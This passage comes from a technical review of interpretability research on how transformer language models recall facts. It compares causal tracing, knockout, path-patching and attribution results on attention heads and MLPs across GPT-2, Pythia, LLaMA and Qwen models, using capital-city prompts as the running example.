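GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia have much in common, so results they share may not hold for later designs. Choe, Cho and colleagues ran the older tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly (*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, 2025).

In most GPT and LLaMA models, causal tracing gave the familiar result that restoring early MLPs at the subject's last token recovered much of the answer. Choe and colleagues call these layers "early" and Meng and colleagues called them "middle", but either term could reasonably describe layer 15 of 48. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention at the same token had notably large effects, concentrated in the fourth layer.

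Severing experiments by Choe and colleagues seemed to contradict this. They restored the subject's state, then put back the corrupted output of either attention or the MLP in the layers where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table gives the resulting loss of indirect effect, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Model | Loss from severing MLPs | Loss from severing attention |
|---|---|---|
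| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, attention matters least in the two models where tracing showed it was important. A third test reversed the ranking again. Choe and colleagues zeroed the updates to the subject's last token over five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words associated with the subject. Zeroing the early attention updates in the Qwen and DeepSeek models greatly reduced this count.

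Their explanation is that if one attention layer fails to deliver a piece of information, it can reach the same position by another route, so severing that layer has little effect. An MLP works on one position alone, and nothing else supplies its output directly. Zeroing five attention layers in a row blocks many of these other routes.

This explanation is plausible, but the two tests also differ in other ways. Severing inserts a corrupted output, while the knockout inserts zeros, which can put the residual stream in a state that later layers don't normally receive. Severing also measures the probability of the right answer, whereas the knockout counts related words, and a model could lose many words associated with Finland but still predict Helsinki. Running both tests over the same layers with the same outcome measure would show how much the detours explain.

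Qwen models seem to need early attention as well as early MLPs to recall facts, rather than attention alone, and they seem to need early attention more than most GPT and LLaMA models do. The MLP column shows that severing the MLPs impairs Qwen-2.5-1.5B about as much as LLaMA-3.2-1B. Choe and colleagues' own results for the wider Qwen family also show both attention and MLPs contributing in the early layers.

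Choe and colleagues found that early attention had stronger effects in the Qwen models than in the GPT models, even on 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Such subjects need no assembling, which suggests that the difference doesn't come only from early attention layers assembling names, as layers 0 and 1 do for the athletes in Pythia. Early attention may be storing associations in its own weights or gathering context that the MLPs need, but the experiments don't show which.

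Model family is also only a rough guide to where recall is concentrated. GPT-2 Large showed a substantial early-attention effect in causal tracing. In the knockout test, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended mainly on early attention, unlike the 1B and 8B LLaMA models. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and LLaMA models with further training, and they mostly resemble the models they started from, although the 7B Qwen-based model gave inconsistent results. The match between Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek descendant is therefore not independent confirmation. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of heads, attention type, and tokeniser and vocabulary size, and none of these alone predicted where a model's recall was concentrated.

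### Swapping outputs at the last position

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) intervened at the last position of CounterFact prompts, not at the subject. The most influential component was the first MLP in GPT-2 small and the first attention layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Because of where they intervened, these results don't necessarily confirm the difference between GPT and Qwen.

For each component, they compared two ways of breaking it. One replaces its output with the same component's output on another prompt, chosen so that the model's lead for the right answer and its broad attribution pattern are similar. The other replaces the output with zeros. If $Y$ is the logit difference, the sensitivity to swapping is

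$$S_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

with a matching formula for zeroing. When swapping does more harm than zeroing, the component is probably delivering specific content, because the wrong content is worse than none. For the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the ratio was 2.31. Swapping ranked this MLP first among 24 components, while direct logit attribution ranked it eleventh and zeroing ranked it ninth.

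Guo, Du and Chen also tested what information the first MLP's output carries, using replacement prompts that shared the subject, the relation or neither. The MLP's swap sensitivity was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when only the relation differed, and 0.081 when only the subject differed. In the running example, replacing its output with the one from "The capital of Norway is" would do fairly little harm, while using the one from "The currency of Finland is" would do much more. The MLP's output therefore mainly carries information about the relation.

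Some of that information may be very simple. In their opening example, the model completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Inserting the first MLP's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" drops "Yahoo" from first place to 95th. One prompt ends in "by" and the other in "in", and the first MLP at the last position has had little chance to learn about much besides that final word. (The example is also an odd test of recall, because the answer is already in the prompt.)

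Attention in layer 9 of GPT-2 small showed the opposite pattern. Its swap sensitivity was 0.067 when both subject and relation differed and 0.014 when the subject stayed the same. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that relation information reaches the last position early and subject information reaches it later.

GPT-2 small does not look up Helsinki in its first MLP. The Qwen result doesn't replicate the finding of Choe and colleagues, because it concerns the last position, while theirs concerns the subject's last token. Both studies found that early attention matters more in this Qwen model than in GPT-2, but they may be measuring different functions of that attention.

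### Removing spans of MLPs and attention

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) wanted a signal that would warn when a model was about to generate a false statement, so they looked for the layers that matter most when it generates a true one. Using trivia questions that the models could already answer, they zeroed the MLPs in seven consecutive layers at a time and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell.

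The largest drop came from layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20–26 in Mistral-7B and 12–18 in Qwen2.5-7B, although the effect was spread more evenly in Qwen. In a comparison of components, removing MLPs lowered the answer's log-probability by 9.588, removing attention by 3.859, and removing both by 8.437. Removing both had a smaller effect than removing the MLPs alone, so the separate effects of MLPs and attention can't simply be added together.

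These peaks are later than the lookup in Pythia, and MLPs dominate even though one of the models is a Qwen. Neither result is strong evidence against the earlier studies, because Ryu and colleagues left layers 0–7 out of the search. They expected those layers to handle general language processing, which could confuse the measurement. This excluded the early attention that Choe and colleagues found important in Qwen, and it would have excluded MLPs 2 to 6 in Pythia. The test also doesn't separate the MLPs' work at the subject from their work at the last position, so a peak at layers 20–26 in Mistral could come from looking up the fact, writing the answer, or both.

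### How the number of layers changes the location

Researchers usually restore or remove several layers at once because single layers tend to have small effects. The MLP and attention figures from Meng and colleagues come from runs of ten restored layers. If the effects of separate layers simply added up, the effect of a window $W$ would be

$$E_W \approx \sum_{\ell \in W} e_\ell$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of layer $\ell$ alone. Ten layers worth 0.03 each would then score 0.30 together, more than a single layer worth 0.23 surrounded by layers that do nothing. A chart of window effects would put its highest peak where no individual layer does much. It would also turn the single important layer into a plateau about ten layers wide.

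Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) encountered this problem in LLaDA-8B, as reported in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. A diffusion language model fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one, and its tokens can attend to those before and after them. They adapted causal tracing by masking the subject instead of adding noise, and rescaled the indirect effect so that 1 means complete recovery of the answer. With a window of ten layers, the subject's tokens showed two peaks, at layers 0–8 and 18–25, and MLPs dominated both. It looked as though the model retrieved the fact early and then did something important with it much later.

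Testing one layer at a time removed the second peak. Only attention in layer 0 had a large effect, about 0.23, and no single MLP had an effect much above 0.03. Guo, Mao and Guo conclude that the late peak was the sum of many small, redundant contributions, not a second retrieval site.

The single-layer test can't establish that by itself, though, because it makes the early MLPs look just as unimportant. What sets the early block apart is how much it recovers when its parts are restored together:

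| Restored at the subject | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 MLP | −0.015 |
| Layer 0 attention | 0.238 |
| MLPs 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Layer 0 attention and MLPs 1–8 | 0.943 |
| All of layers 0–8 | 0.936 |

Restoring the eight MLPs together recovers 0.781, much more than the sum of their individual effects, which are at most about 0.03 each and roughly 0.24 in total. Each MLP's effect seems to depend on the outputs of the others, which aren't restored when only a single layer is. Once layers 0–8 are restored, restoring the late layers recovers almost nothing more. The late layers seem to pass along information that the early layers have already retrieved.

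Layer 0 attention mostly carries the wording of the relation into the subject's position. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation words in that layer, 84% of the attention's effect remained. In a left-to-right language model, the subject's tokens can't attend to a relation that comes after them, so LLaDA's early lookup depends on the question in a way that Pythia's athlete lookup does not. The layers involved probably won't be the same in GPT-2 or Qwen, but the effect of the window on the chart could arise in any of these models.

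Geva and colleagues checked their result with windows of 1 to 21 layers. The relation still reached the last position before the subject did, except that blocking the relation words in a single layer of GPT-2 made no significant difference. Wider windows gave larger drops, so the size of an effect can't be compared across studies that use different widths, even when the order of events can.

Removing the same number of layers from every model doesn't solve the problem either. Choe and colleagues zeroed five consecutive layers in each model, which is about a tenth of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers but nearly a third of LLaMA-3.2-1B's 16. In the smaller model, one knockout can remove both the layers that assemble a name and the layers that look up the fact.

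## How attention heads raise the correct name

After the early layers have built a representation of Finland at the word "Finland", attention heads bring some of it to the last position. When the prompt doesn't contain the answer, some heads raise the score of "Helsinki" directly, while others only carry "Finland" to the last position. When the prompt contains a false answer, the best-documented heads favour the stored fact mainly by lowering the false answer's score.

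### Two heads in GPT-2 small

Lv and colleagues made 225 prompts by combining 15 sentence templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", with 15 countries. The countries include France, Japan and Egypt, and none of the capitals is obscure. Their most detailed results come from GPT-2 small. They repeated parts of the analysis on larger GPT-2 models, on Meta's OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and on a second set of prompts about which company developed a product.

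To find the important heads, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output only along a chosen route. They replaced each head's output at the last position with its average over the whole set of prompts, let the change reach the final residual stream, and measured

$$\Delta\pi = \left(\frac{\hat{\pi}}{\pi} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

where $\pi$ is the capital's centred logit in the normal run and $\hat{\pi}$ its value after the replacement. A large drop means that the head had been helping. The two heads that helped most were L9H8 and L10H0.

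Using an average limits this search to heads whose output depends on the country. Every prompt asks for a capital, so a head that raised every capital's score equally would write nearly the same vector for each prompt, and the average would preserve it.

Both heads attend mainly to the country's name. The more attention a head gave to the name, the further its output pointed along the country's row of the unembedding matrix, with correlations of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0. These correlations show that the heads carry the subject, such as "France". They are not evidence that the heads write the capital, "Paris", which has a different row.

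Lv and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at the country's position by L9H8's OV matrix, decoded the result, and found correct capitals among the five highest-scoring tokens. Some capitals appeared even when they used only the country's embedding, before any layer had added to it. The head's own weights must therefore contain some links between countries and capitals. L9H8 was inactive on the prompts about products, so its role seems limited to certain subjects.

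L10H0 is harder to interpret. It was active on both sets of prompts, and its weights showed no mapping from countries to capitals, yet it had one of the two largest effects on the capital's logit. Lv and colleagues say it amplifies L9H8 or whatever answer is already strong in the stream. Part of the effect may come from later MLPs, because path patching usually holds the other heads fixed but lets MLPs respond to the change.

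Alternatively, L10H0 may copy the capital from the country's position, where earlier layers may already have added it. If so, a head that copies everything stored at "France" would also copy "Paris", and carrying the subject could not be sharply separated from promoting the answer.

Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, mostly suppress the country's name, but the capital's probability doesn't seem to depend on them. When Lv and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages that no longer identified the country, the country's name lost less probability in layer 10, yet the capital's probability rose slightly instead of falling. Something else in layer 11 still lowered the country's name, so the test doesn't rule out that suppressing "France" helps "Paris" win.

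The larger models also have heads that carry the country to the last position, such as L19H15 in OPT-1.3B and L19H8 and L21H15 in Llama-2-7B. When the prompt to GPT-2 small includes a worked example, another head, L8H11, brings the country's name in earlier. L8H6 attends to the capital in the example, which may indicate that the next word should be a city.

### Contributions that add up to the answer

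Chughtai and colleagues studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: England has the capital city of", mostly in Pythia-2.8B. They divided each head's direct contribution to the right answer into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. They called a head a subject head if the subject's part was on average more than ten times the relation's part, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

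Subject heads write facts about the subject regardless of which fact would complete the prompt. For example, some increase the logit of "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Head L17H2 covers places more generally. When applied to the representation of Stephen Hawking, it produces "England", "Britain" and "London".

Relation heads do the reverse. On the England prompt, the strongest one ranks "city" first and "London" eighth, with "Paris", "Delhi" and "Dublin" lower. Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different subjects. The swap did not hurt performance on the sports prompts on average, and it only slightly reduced the logit difference on prompts about countries. These heads therefore contribute very little information about which subject the prompt names.

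Neither kind of head needs to identify the answer alone. Suppose one head adds 2 to the scores of "Finnish", "Nokia" and "Helsinki", and another adds 2 to the scores of "Oslo", "Stockholm" and "Helsinki". "Helsinki" gets 4 in total, and the other four words get 2 each. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif and compare it to recognising multiples of six by giving a number one point if it is even and one point if it is a multiple of three, then accepting any number that scores above 1.5.

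The model's top predictions include names from both lists. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia-2.8B ranks France first, followed by Belgium, which fits only the relation, and Paris, which fits only the subject.

A single mixed head can add the contributions from the relation and the name. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", L22H15 added 1.082 to "games" and 1.026 to "basketball" from the relation words, and another 0.397 to "basketball" from the name. The head's total was 1.427 for "basketball" and 1.354 for "games", so the smaller contribution from the name moved "basketball" ahead of "games".

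Geva and colleagues give a different account, in which attention extracts the attribute that the relation specifies. The two accounts may be compatible, because Geva and colleagues decoded the combined output of a whole attention layer, which can rank Helsinki first even if no single head does.

Across the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's centred logit, relation heads 24% and mixed heads 27%, with most of the remainder coming from MLPs. These figures leave out several components that lowered the answer's score. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct path to the logits, which avoids a problem with ordinary knockouts, where later components compensate for what was removed. The table shows how much this raised the loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability.

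| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% |
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% |

For capitals, removing the relation heads increased the loss the most of the three removals, although these heads barely distinguish Helsinki from Oslo. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the correct capital typically had a probability of about 24% in the normal run, 9% without the subject heads and 1% without the relation heads. The loss depends on how the correct capital scores against the entire vocabulary, and without the relation heads, city names in general score lower relative to other words.

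How much each group matters varies widely between relations, so the overall shares are a poor guide to any particular fact. Chughtai and colleagues also found all three kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, in shorter checks on sports and countries.

Attribution by source token can also miss information that moved between tokens earlier in the model. In Pythia-6.9B, head L26H6 attended only to the relation words but still favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation words from attending to the name, the head favoured the same sports for every player. Information about the player had evidently reached the relation words before the head read from them. This can happen only when the relation follows the subject. In "The capital of Finland is", only "is" comes after the country, so the word "capital" cannot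 carry information about Finland.

### What directs the attention

These results describe what heads write once they attend to the subject, but what makes them attend to it is less clear. Lv and colleagues tried to trace the inputs to the queries and keys of the two main heads in GPT-2 small. They found many earlier heads with very small individual effects and suspect that several routes can replace one another.

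Some subject heads barely depend on the question. In Pythia-2.8B, L22H17 attends strongly to the names of basketball players regardless of the question, and less to the names of other athletes. L17H2 attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or city, so the relation influences the answer by changing where the head attends. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, all involving facts about countries.

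Each prompt in both studies contains only one entity, so it is easy to attend to the right one. A head that attended to any country name would succeed on "The capital of Finland is" but might fail on "Unlike Sweden, whose capital is well known, Finland has its capital in". The experiments therefore show little about how a model chooses between two possible subjects.

### When the prompt contains another city

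*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* examines how a model answers when the prompt gives a false capital, such as London for Poland, but the model has memorised the correct one, Warsaw. The researchers combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, then counted how often a model answered with the false city and how often with the memorised capital.

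They also counted how often each country and city appeared in the Pile, the 210 million documents used to train the Pythia models. The more often a country appeared, the more often Pythia-1.4B gave the memorised capital. The model was also more likely to repeat a false city if it was rare, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, than if it was common, such as Beijing.

The second effect is surprising if one expects common tokens such as "Beijing" to be easier to produce. Perhaps the model's strong association between Beijing and China interferes with using the city as the capital of Poland, but the counts can't show this. As models grew, up to 2.8 billion parameters, they gave the memorised answer more often, first for the most frequent countries and then for less frequent ones.

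To find the heads involved, the researchers measured each head's contribution to the logit difference between the two cities. In Pythia-1.4B, L15H7 pushed this difference toward the memorised capital. They then scaled the head's output by multiplying its value vectors by a constant. A constant of −0.7 raised the share of answers that repeated the false city from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head raised memorised answers only to 50%.

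A negative constant reverses the head's output, so these figures exaggerate the effect of removing the head. A head that had added 1 to Warsaw's logit would now subtract 0.7, a change of 1.7.

The intervention also doesn't establish that L15H7 promotes Warsaw. A head that lowered London's logit would produce the same favourable logit difference. Reversing that head would raise London's logit, and strengthening it would lower London's logit further without raising Warsaw's, which would fit the lopsided results well. The researchers instead suggest that strengthening the head has a weak effect because the memorised facts may be in the MLPs, so adjusting attention alone might not be enough.

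They also decomposed the head's OV matrix into its main output directions and found many geographical words. This links the head to geography but doesn't show whether it promotes or suppresses those words, because the decomposition leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary. The head's role is also narrow. When they applied the same settings to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, both memorised and copied answers became less common and invalid answers more common.

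### Lowering the copied answer

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined the logits of the true and false answers separately, which can distinguish promoting one answer from suppressing the other. They gave each of two models 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of cases.

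Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution from heads that favoured the factual answer. Both attended mainly to the false answer and lowered its logit more than any other heads in the network did, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average. They did not raise the true answer, whose logit in their outputs was below the average for their layers. Disabling both heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

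The heads that promoted the false answer attended to the same word as the other group. The two groups can be told apart only by their logit contributions, which Gema and colleagues use to rank heads. One of the promoting heads, L10H0, also carries the country's name in Lv and colleagues' prompts. It seems to copy whatever it attends to, which is the subject in Lv and colleagues' experiment and the false answer in the other.

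Ortu and colleagues also multiplied the suppressing heads' attention to the false answer by five. In GPT-2 small, changing only two attention weights this way raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three raised it from 30% to 50%. The altered heads lower "Google" without raising "Apple", so other components must already have brought "Apple" close to the top. In this test, suppression determines which of two available answers the model gives, but it does not retrieve the fact.

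Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that each model completed correctly when the prompt contained no false statement. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, checked this and found that GPT-2 small ranked the fact first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. For GPT-2 small, 50% may therefore be close to the most that suppressing the false answer could achieve, but it is well below the share of facts that Pythia-6.9B ranks first when the prompt contains no false statement.

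With corrected datasets, Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main findings about heads in both models. They did not find the same concentration in Llama 3.1 8B, where one head, L27H20, strongly favoured the false answer but support for the fact was spread across several heads. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", the false answer's logit dropped markedly. Part of its advantage in the original prompts probably came from the models' tendency to complete a repeated sentence the same way.

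In some categories, the subject's name already contains the right answer. A model can then produce the answer by copying it from the name, so these prompts are a poor test of recall.

The results of Ortu and colleagues leave open whether the suppressing heads respond to falsehood or just to repetition. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by putting true statements in the prompt. After "iPhone was developed by Apple", a head that suppresses only answers the model treats as false should not suppress "Apple", but a general copy suppressor should. The heads suppressed true answers too, so strengthening these heads can make a model less likely to give a correct answer that is in the prompt. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' account of L10H7 as a general copy suppressor.

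Campregher and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, the share of factual answers peaked when they multiplied the attention weights by about ten. At higher multipliers, the model increasingly gave neither of the two answers, as one would expect if the heads can suppress a word but not supply a replacement.

The heads' effects varied with the subject matter, more so in Pythia-6.9B than in GPT-2 small. This is compatible with the weaker specialisation that Dotsinski and colleagues found in Llama, because the two findings concern different properties. A head may handle a narrower range of topics while sharing the work on each topic with more heads.

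Copy suppression plays an unusually large role when the prompt supplies a false answer. On the prompts with "not" in *How Language Models Process Negation*, attention worked mainly by promoting answers, so suppression isn't how it generally settles a competition between them.

### Promoting the name or carrying the subject

The strict version of the attention claim requires heads to raise the correct name more than other names that fit the relation. In Pythia-2.8B, subject and mixed heads appear to do this, and together they supply about 45% of the answer's centred logit. Relation heads and MLPs supply slightly more than half, but they raise many fitting names without favouring the right one. If these proportions are roughly correct, most of the answer's lead over similar names comes from attention.

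In GPT-2 small, attention has a more mixed role. L9H8 writes both the country and some capitals. There is clearer evidence that L10H0 carries the country than that it converts the country into its capital. After the heads in layer 10 write their outputs, the country's name still scores higher than the capital, and the MLP in that layer reverses the order.

Word order doesn't seem to explain the difference from Pythia. When Lv and colleagues changed their prompts to "X's capital is", L9H8 and L10H0 remained the important heads. Different methods could explain part of the difference, since path patching between countries misses relation heads, and attribution doesn't count what a later MLP does with a head's output. Measuring L9H8's contributions to the country, the right capital and several wrong capitals would allow a more direct comparison.

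Copy suppression cannot separate Helsinki from Stockholm in the Finland prompt, because neither name appears in it. It can only lower the logits of words that do appear, such as "Finland" and "capital". The difference between the two cities must come from either heads that raise Helsinki's logit more or an MLP that uses the subject information attention heads deliver.

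## How late feed-forward layers write the answer

For the prompt "The capital of Finland is", attention heads supply part of Helsinki's logit, and the MLPs at the last position supply much of the rest. A late MLP might store the fact that Finland's capital is Helsinki and write that name. Or it might write something less specific, such as a boost to every capital, while the heads determine which capital the model predicts. Either would sharply raise Helsinki's logit in the late layers.

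### From neurons to a name

If an MLP receives the vector $x$ at the last position, its output is, leaving out bias terms,

$$m(x) = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The vector $k_i$ determines what neuron $i$ responds to, $g$ is the nonlinear function, and $v_i$ is the vector that the neuron writes. Llama and other recent models multiply each activation by a second dot product, but the output is still a weighted sum of the same fixed vectors. The MLP's direct contribution to Helsinki's logit is therefore

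$$\frac{w_H \cdot m(x)}{\rho} = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\, \frac{w_H \cdot v_i}{\rho}$$

where $w_H$ is Helsinki's unembedding row and $\rho$ the final normalisation scale. Training fixes the vectors $v_i$, so the prompt can only change how strongly each neuron contributes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's input is 2 for Finland plus 2 for "capital of", minus a threshold of 3, and that $g$ turns negative values into zero. Either clue alone gives −1, so the neuron writes nothing. Together they give 1, and the neuron writes a vector that raises Helsinki's logit by 3. A second neuron gets no input from the country and has a threshold of 1, so it activates on every question about a capital and raises the logits of all capitals by 3. On the Finland prompt, both neurons add 3 to Helsinki's logit.

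Comparing prompts separates them. For prompts about capitals, the MLP's output for country $s$ can be written as

$$m(s) = \bar{m} + \delta(s)$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average output over all countries and $\delta(s)$ is whatever is particular to one country. The average part can favour capitals over common words, but it is the same for Finland and Sweden, so only $\delta$ can help the model tell them apart. A direct test is

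$$D = \frac{(w_H - w_S)\cdot\big(m(\text{Finland}) - m(\text{Sweden})\big)}{\rho}$$

with $w_S$ as Stockholm's row and $\rho$ treated as equal for both prompts. In the earlier invented example, the late MLP gave Helsinki 6.0 and Stockholm 5.5. If it gives them the same amounts on the Sweden prompt, it simply prefers Helsinki whatever the country, and $D$ is 0. If it gives them 5.0 and 6.2 there, $D$ is 1.7, and the MLP is helping to choose. Published measurements mostly describe either the shared part or the part that varies, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

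### From the country's name to its capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, tracked a model's intermediate predictions on prompts that included one worked example. As Lv and colleagues summarise the result, the country's name rose first and the capital then overtook it. Merullo and colleagues compared this to forming a function's argument and then applying the function, get_capital(X), and they attributed the second step mainly to MLPs. They also found that the update an MLP made on one capital prompt could produce the capitals of other countries when applied to them.

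Word2vec is an older method of representing words as vectors, in which the step from Poland to Warsaw is roughly the same as the step from China to Beijing. An MLP could use this regularity by adding one fixed vector $b$ that leads from countries to capitals. Helsinki's lead over Stockholm would then be

$$\frac{(w_H - w_S)\cdot(r + b)}{\rho} = \frac{(w_H - w_S)\cdot r}{\rho} + \frac{(w_H - w_S)\cdot b}{\rho}$$

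where $r$ is the stream before the update. If $b$ came from a prompt about Poland, the last term has the same value on the Finland prompt as on the Sweden prompt, apart from differences in $\rho$. Any reason to prefer Helsinki for Finland must already be in $r$, either because the vector for "Finland" lies closer to "Helsinki" than to "Stockholm" or because a head has written some of the answer. The more countries a single update works for, the less likely it is to contain the name of any particular capital.

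Lv and colleagues looked for such a vector inside the MLPs of GPT-2 small, using their 225 prompts about capitals. They approximated each MLP's output as

$$\tilde{m}^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \sum_h w^{\ell,h} a^{\ell,h} + w^{\ell,r}\, r^{\ell}$$

where $a^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer and $r^{\ell}$ the stream entering the layer. The coefficients $w$ are single numbers. A positive one means that the MLP adds more of what the head wrote, and a negative one means that it cancels some of it. The intercept $b^{\ell}$ is one vector for all the prompts.

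In layer 9, ten of the twelve heads had negative coefficients. L9H8, which carries the country's name and some capitals, had the highest, at 0.08. Lv and colleagues conclude that this layer's MLP makes L9H8's information stand out. But the MLP adds the equivalent of only 8% of L9H8's output, while it removes the equivalent of 64% of L9H11's, so L9H8 probably gains more from the MLP cancelling other heads.

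The MLP in layer 10 moves the capital ahead of the country, but when Lv and colleagues decoded its output by itself, both names had a probability of about zero. The output was almost perpendicular to both names' unembedding rows, with average cosine similarities of 0.048 for the country and 0.034 for the capital, which is not what we would expect if the MLP wrote the capital's name directly.

Lv and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in the residual connection. If the stream holds "France" and the next word should be "Paris", the most economical update is the difference, Paris minus France, which need not resemble "Paris". To check this, they projected the MLP's output onto the plane containing the two names' rows. Its cosine similarity with the direction from country to capital was 0.361, while that of the intercept was 0.946. Changing the prompts to "X's capital is" gave 0.944 for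 the intercept. They found similar intercepts in other models:

| Model and task | Layer (from 0) | Total layers | Cosine of intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, capitals | 10 | 12 | 0.946 |
| GPT-2 small, product developers | 8 | 12 | 0.635 |
| GPT-2 medium, capitals | 15 | 24 | 0.661 |
| GPT-2 large, capitals | 27 | 36 | 0.821 |
| Llama-2-7B, capitals | 19 and 22 | 32 | 0.882 and 0.772 |
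| Llama-2-7B-chat, capitals | 19 and 22 | 32 | 0.816 and 0.864 |

These cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because projecting onto a plane discards everything else in the vector, and the cosine can be high even if the part in the plane is tiny. For any one country, a random direction in the plane would score above 0.946 about one time in ten and above 0.661 more than one time in four. Consistent alignment over many countries is less likely to occur by chance, but the cosine still does not measure how many logits the intercept adds. The averages for the whole output also fit this account poorly. With cosines of 0.048 and 0.034, the MLP would directly favour the capital only if the capital's row were at least 1.4 times as long as the country's, unless the cosines vary widely between prompts.

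The fit may hide a country-specific lookup. Lv and colleagues report an error of about 1% of the output's length in layer 10, but they calculate it from the mean squared error. If that mean is taken over the vector's 768 entries, as is usual, the whole error vector is about 27% as long as the output. When they replaced the real outputs with the fitted ones, the capital's average logit barely changed (13.08 and 13.15), but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions was 0.21. A neuron that responds only to "Finland" together with "capital of" would contribute mainly to the error, because its output is neither the same for every country nor a scaled copy of what a head wrote.

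OPT-1.3B did not follow the pattern. On a prompt about England's capital, the intercept of MLP 20 had a cosine of 0.778 with the direction from "England" to "not", but only 0.1 with the direction from "England" to "London". Lv and colleagues report that, across this MLP, "not" rose from 1.32% to 4.97% and "England" from 67.40% to 74.40%, while "London" fell from 4.17% to 3.21%. These figures conflict with their statement that "London" gained only as a by-product of the fall in "England".

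### The same boost for every country

Chughtai and colleagues measured more directly what MLPs write. For Pythia-2.8B, they summed the direct contributions of all the MLPs at the last position and ranked the vocabulary by the total. On "Fact: England has the capital city of", the top five tokens are Budapest, Oslo, Birmingham, Belfast and Cincinnati. Helsinki comes 21st, and London, which the full model ranks first, is not among the top 51. For a prompt about which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the top tokens include Niger, Georgia and the first piece of Burkina Faso, but France is not in the top 50.

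The contributions also varied little with the subject. Some cities got larger contributions than others, but each city's contribution was roughly the same whichever country the prompt named. In the terms above, most of the MLPs' direct effect was $\bar{m}$ rather than $\delta$.

The list for England contains a suspicious number of English towns, including Manchester, Brighton, Leeds and Hull. Some information about England may be reaching the MLPs, or the MLPs may boost any city that English text often mentions. The small variation between subjects favours the second explanation, but Chughtai and colleagues show it only for a selection of cities. The equivalent list for Brazil or Russia, both in their dataset, would help decide between the two.

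Even a token with a low rank may get a large boost. One just outside the top 51 of about 50,000 tokens may get nearly as much as Budapest. Across the whole dataset, MLPs supplied 30% of the right answer's centred logit, more than any of the three groups of heads. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the MLPs' direct path to the logits, the loss on capitals rose by 223%, slightly more than it did without the relation heads. The loss rose by 483% for sports and by 714% for professors' universities. The model relies on this boost to produce "London", even though it does little to favour London over Oslo.

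Chughtai and colleagues also swapped all the MLP outputs at the last position between prompts about different athletes. On average this did not shift the predictions toward the other athlete's sport, so these MLPs seem to carry little information about who the athlete is. But for some other relations, the MLPs did have substantial indirect effects that depended on the subject, which the researchers leave unexplained. Their comparisons with other models cover attention heads but not MLPs.

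These results are closer to those of Lv and colleagues than the two descriptions suggest. The component that Lv and colleagues isolate is the same for all 15 countries, although they describe an MLP that takes "France" and generates a component leading to "Paris", which sounds like a lookup. The shared component could work by raising the scores of capitals and lowering those of countries in general, much as the MLPs in Pythia do. The table shows what each account predicts for the Finland prompt.

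| What the late MLP does | Helsinki's centred logit | Helsinki minus Stockholm | Helsinki minus "Finland" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up Finland's capital | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Adds a fixed country-to-capital vector | May rise only slightly | Same change as on the Sweden prompt | Rises |
| Boosts all capitals | Rises | Little change | Rises if countries get less of the boost |

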